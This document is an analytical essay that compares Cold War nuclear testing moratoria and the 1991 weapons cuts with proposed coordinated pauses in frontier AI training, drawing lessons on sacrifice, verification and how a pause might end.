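In March 1962, Kennedy said the country had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". Fifteen months later, in a speech at American University, he offered a narrower one. He said the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't, and announced new talks in Moscow. Khrushchev called the speech the best by an American president since Roosevelt. Eight weeks later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

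The pledge required the United States to give up little, since it had finished a long atmospheric series in November and could still test underground. It was also easy to check, because countries could detect atmospheric explosions from outside one another's territory. Negotiators had spent years arguing about inspections to catch underground tests. Khrushchev disliked inspectors partly because, as he later wrote, they would have discovered how weak his country was. The three governments couldn't agree on how to inspect underground tests, so they left them out of the agreement.

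It is hard to say how much the pledge contributed, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders, they had been corresponding secretly, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni nevertheless treated the episode as a test of conciliatory gestures in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967). The sequence of events was close to the one Osgood had recommended a year before the pledge.

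The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty was a success for public health but did much less to slow the arms race. Burr and Montford say it helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. China and France didn't sign and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward.

### Nineteen months without an answer

In 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, tried to restart arms control by stopping all nuclear tests from 6 August. He planned to halt them until January, or longer if the United States joined. It didn't, but he extended the halt several times anyway. In March 1986 he promised that it would last until the next American test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won’t Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn’t*, but he renewed it even after more American tests.

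Reagan's government had several reasons to refuse. It was building a new generation of weapons and wanted to test them. It thought the Soviet Union had rushed through its own tests beforehand and so would lose little by stopping. It also suspected an attempt to obstruct Reagan's missile defence programme. Jack Matlock, a former ambassador to Moscow, wrote in his memoirs that officials who remembered 1961 were determined "never to be taken in again" (quoted in Bidgood and Revill, 2026, *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*). So 24 years later, the collapse of one unverified moratorium was still making it harder to persuade officials to join another.

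The halt was also hard to defend at home. Gorbachev twice used televised speeches to reassure citizens who had written to say that it endangered the country, according to an American analysis in the Reagan Library. In a secret memo in December 1986, senior officials told the Communist Party leadership that the United States had carried out 23 tests during the moratorium and that waiting longer might harm Soviet security. In the memo, which the Wilson Center has published as *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), they also described the moratorium as very important politically. To keep that benefit, they planned to resume only after the first American test of 1987, and to test at about the old rate instead of catching up. The United States tested in February, and the Soviet Union then resumed testing.

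Gorbachev did not get what he asked for. But experts from the two countries began meeting in July 1986 to discuss testing, and in 1988 they measured explosions together at each other's test sites. In 1990 the two governments ratified two older treaties on testing. Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped prepare for this and gradually reduced Western suspicion of Soviet motives. Relations were improving for other reasons too, so it is uncertain how much the moratorium contributed.

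### Eight days in 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships and take its bombers off alert. He would do this whatever Moscow did, but he invited Moscow to take similar steps. The bombers came off alert the next day, according to *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2012). Gorbachev replied on 5 October with comparable cuts and a few more. In January 1992, Bush and Boris Yeltsin, Gorbachev's successor, announced further cuts. According to a later paper of the same name (Koch, 2018), the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the largest reduction in so short a time in the country's history.

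The United States lost little by its main concession, giving up short-range nuclear weapons. Bush's defence secretary, Dick Cheney, said these weapons "no longer have any military value", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms*. The Soviet Union had already proposed many of the measures, and one of its officials estimated that Gorbachev's reply would save about 11 billion roubles during an economic crisis. Bush acted mainly because a failed coup in Moscow that August had made him worry about who controlled Soviet warheads.

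In 1991 Gorbachev announced another one-year halt to nuclear tests. This time members of Congress responded with a bill to stop American tests, which became law in October 1992, and the United States has not tested since. This comparison is the most informative in the history because the same leader made nearly the same offer twice and got different answers. By 1991 the Cold War was ending, the United States had largely finished its new weapons, and Americans had known Gorbachev for six years.

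Bidgood and Revill suggest that Bush's personal approach also helped, since he telephoned Gorbachev before his broadcast. They recommend that governments discuss an initiative privately before announcing it. But Gorbachev gave Reagan about a day's notice in 1985, while Bush gave Moscow only hours, so the amount of warning can't explain the difference.

Neither government set up inspections for the cuts to short-range weapons, and no treaty has ever made those cuts binding.

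### What the matched pauses had in common

| Case | Who stopped | Commercial stakes | Could others see a violation? | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Biologists worldwide, at the request of 11 | Small but growing | Mainly on publication | 7 months | Agreed precautions, then NIH rules |
| H5N1, 2012 | 39 researchers, by agreement | Very small | Mainly on publication | 12 months | Rules in some countries |
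| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Three governments, in parallel | Defence contracts | Yes in the atmosphere, not always underground | 34 months | Soviet Union resumed |
| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | United States, if others held back | Defence contracts | Yes | 8 weeks | Treaty |
| Nuclear tests, 1985 | Soviet Union alone | None | Usually | 19 months | Resumed after an American test |
| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Two governments, in parallel | Defence contracts | Not easily | Permanent cuts, matched in 8 days | Large cuts, no treaty |

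The 1963 and 1991 offers asked the other side to give up something it could spare at the time. The 1958 moratorium collapsed when one government thought it was behind and both militaries had weapons they wanted to test. The United States refused in 1985 because it was midway through a building programme. Bidgood and Revill similarly conclude that such initiatives may be more viable once weapons development has levelled off.

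Gorbachev gave up 19 months of testing, and the Americans did not pause theirs. Bush gave up weapons his own defence secretary considered useless and got a Soviet response in eight days. These cases don't fit well with the idea that a pause must involve a large sacrifice to be convincing. Sacrifice still mattered to some extent. The Americans of 1985 were unimpressed by the Soviet pause because they thought the Soviets were giving up little, whereas Bush's cuts were hard to reverse because he promised to destroy many of the warheads. But keeping the sacrifice small enough for the other side to match seems to have been at least as important as making it large enough to impress them.

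Being able to detect violations mattered less than one might expect. The Soviet Union openly broke the 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing, and the 1991 nuclear cuts went ahead with almost no inspection.

A seventh case shows how easily this conclusion could change. In 1969 President Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons. The United States destroyed its stocks, and in 1972 both superpowers signed a treaty banning such weapons. In 1975 this would have looked like a success, but the treaty had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union went on to build a huge secret programme, which Yeltsin admitted in 1992.

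Bidgood and Revill warn against generalising from their three cases, and adding a few more doesn't help much. They discuss five kinds of influence, such as domestic pressure and the state of weapons development. If none of the five had any effect, and a coin toss decided whether each was present in each case, the chance that at least one would match the outcomes perfectly, in one direction or the other, would be about 76% with three cases and 15% with six. Real influences also occur together, as trust, finished weapons programmes and tight budgets did in 1991. Historians write far more about famous initiatives than about offers that everyone ignored, so successes are probably overrepresented.

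### Comparing the labs

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter argued that society had already paused other dangerous technologies, and cited research that makes viruses more dangerous. The biologists of 1974 resemble the lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, because in both groups the people building a technology raised the alarm. But the biologists worked mostly at universities and depended on public funders who could enforce the later rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have customers and investors, and can profit from an improvement without publishing it. Their position is closer to the race for insulin than to the moratorium.

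Like the flu pause, Anthropic's pretraining delay has a minimum length but no fixed end. If several labs paused together on these terms, they could easily disagree about whether the safeguards were good enough to resume, as Canada and the Netherlands did about containment.

Arms control is the more common comparison. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes Anthropic's June essay as a call for "AI arms control". The trade-press essay *What If Anthropic Is Right* compares the coordinated pause Anthropic proposed with nuclear deterrence, which it calls a "brake pedal". Deterrence is a weaker comparison than arms control because it discouraged countries from using their weapons but didn't stop them from building more, and because a lab that trains a stronger model faces no retaliation.

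Amodei himself, Huamani and Chan reported, draws an analogy with the treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent. But an old missile still deters an attack, whereas last year's model is worth little once a rival has a much better one. Labs under a speed limit would therefore need constant reassurance that nobody was going faster. Satellites could count missile silos, but they cannot see what a data centre is training. The 1972 agreement also limited missile launchers but not the warheads on each missile, so both superpowers added warheads. Labs could similarly respond to a limit on large training runs by putting more effort into better algorithms and later training.

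The 1958 nuclear testing moratorium is probably the closest precedent for a parallel pause by the labs. A few rivals stopped their most conspicuous activity without a treaty, continued smaller experiments and disagreed about inspection. The superpowers later moved their tests underground, much as OpenAI moved chips from Astra to other models in August 2026. An important difference is that a lab could restart training in secret, whereas a large nuclear test was hard to hide.

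Anthropic's November delay has more in common with Gorbachev's moratorium. Anthropic had released new models three weeks before announcing the delay, so a suspicious rival could say that it had first finished what it wanted to do, as Reagan said of the Soviet tests. But Gorbachev repeatedly invited the United States to join his moratorium over a year and a half, while Anthropic never asked a named rival to match its delay.

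Conditions in 2026 are least like those of 1991, because AI models are still improving quickly and every lab is preparing a stronger one. The labs' closest equivalent to that year's exchange is their promises about outside evaluators, which were also fairly easy to match. That is a reason to begin with small steps, as Osgood advised, instead of a long halt to training.

Labs that pause will also have to decide how to restart. In 1961 the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing at a rapid pace after two days' notice, and American officials still resented this in 1985. In 1986 it announced in advance its conditions for resuming tests, planned to return to its earlier pace, and offered to stop again at any time. A lab that ended a pause this way would find it easier to propose another.
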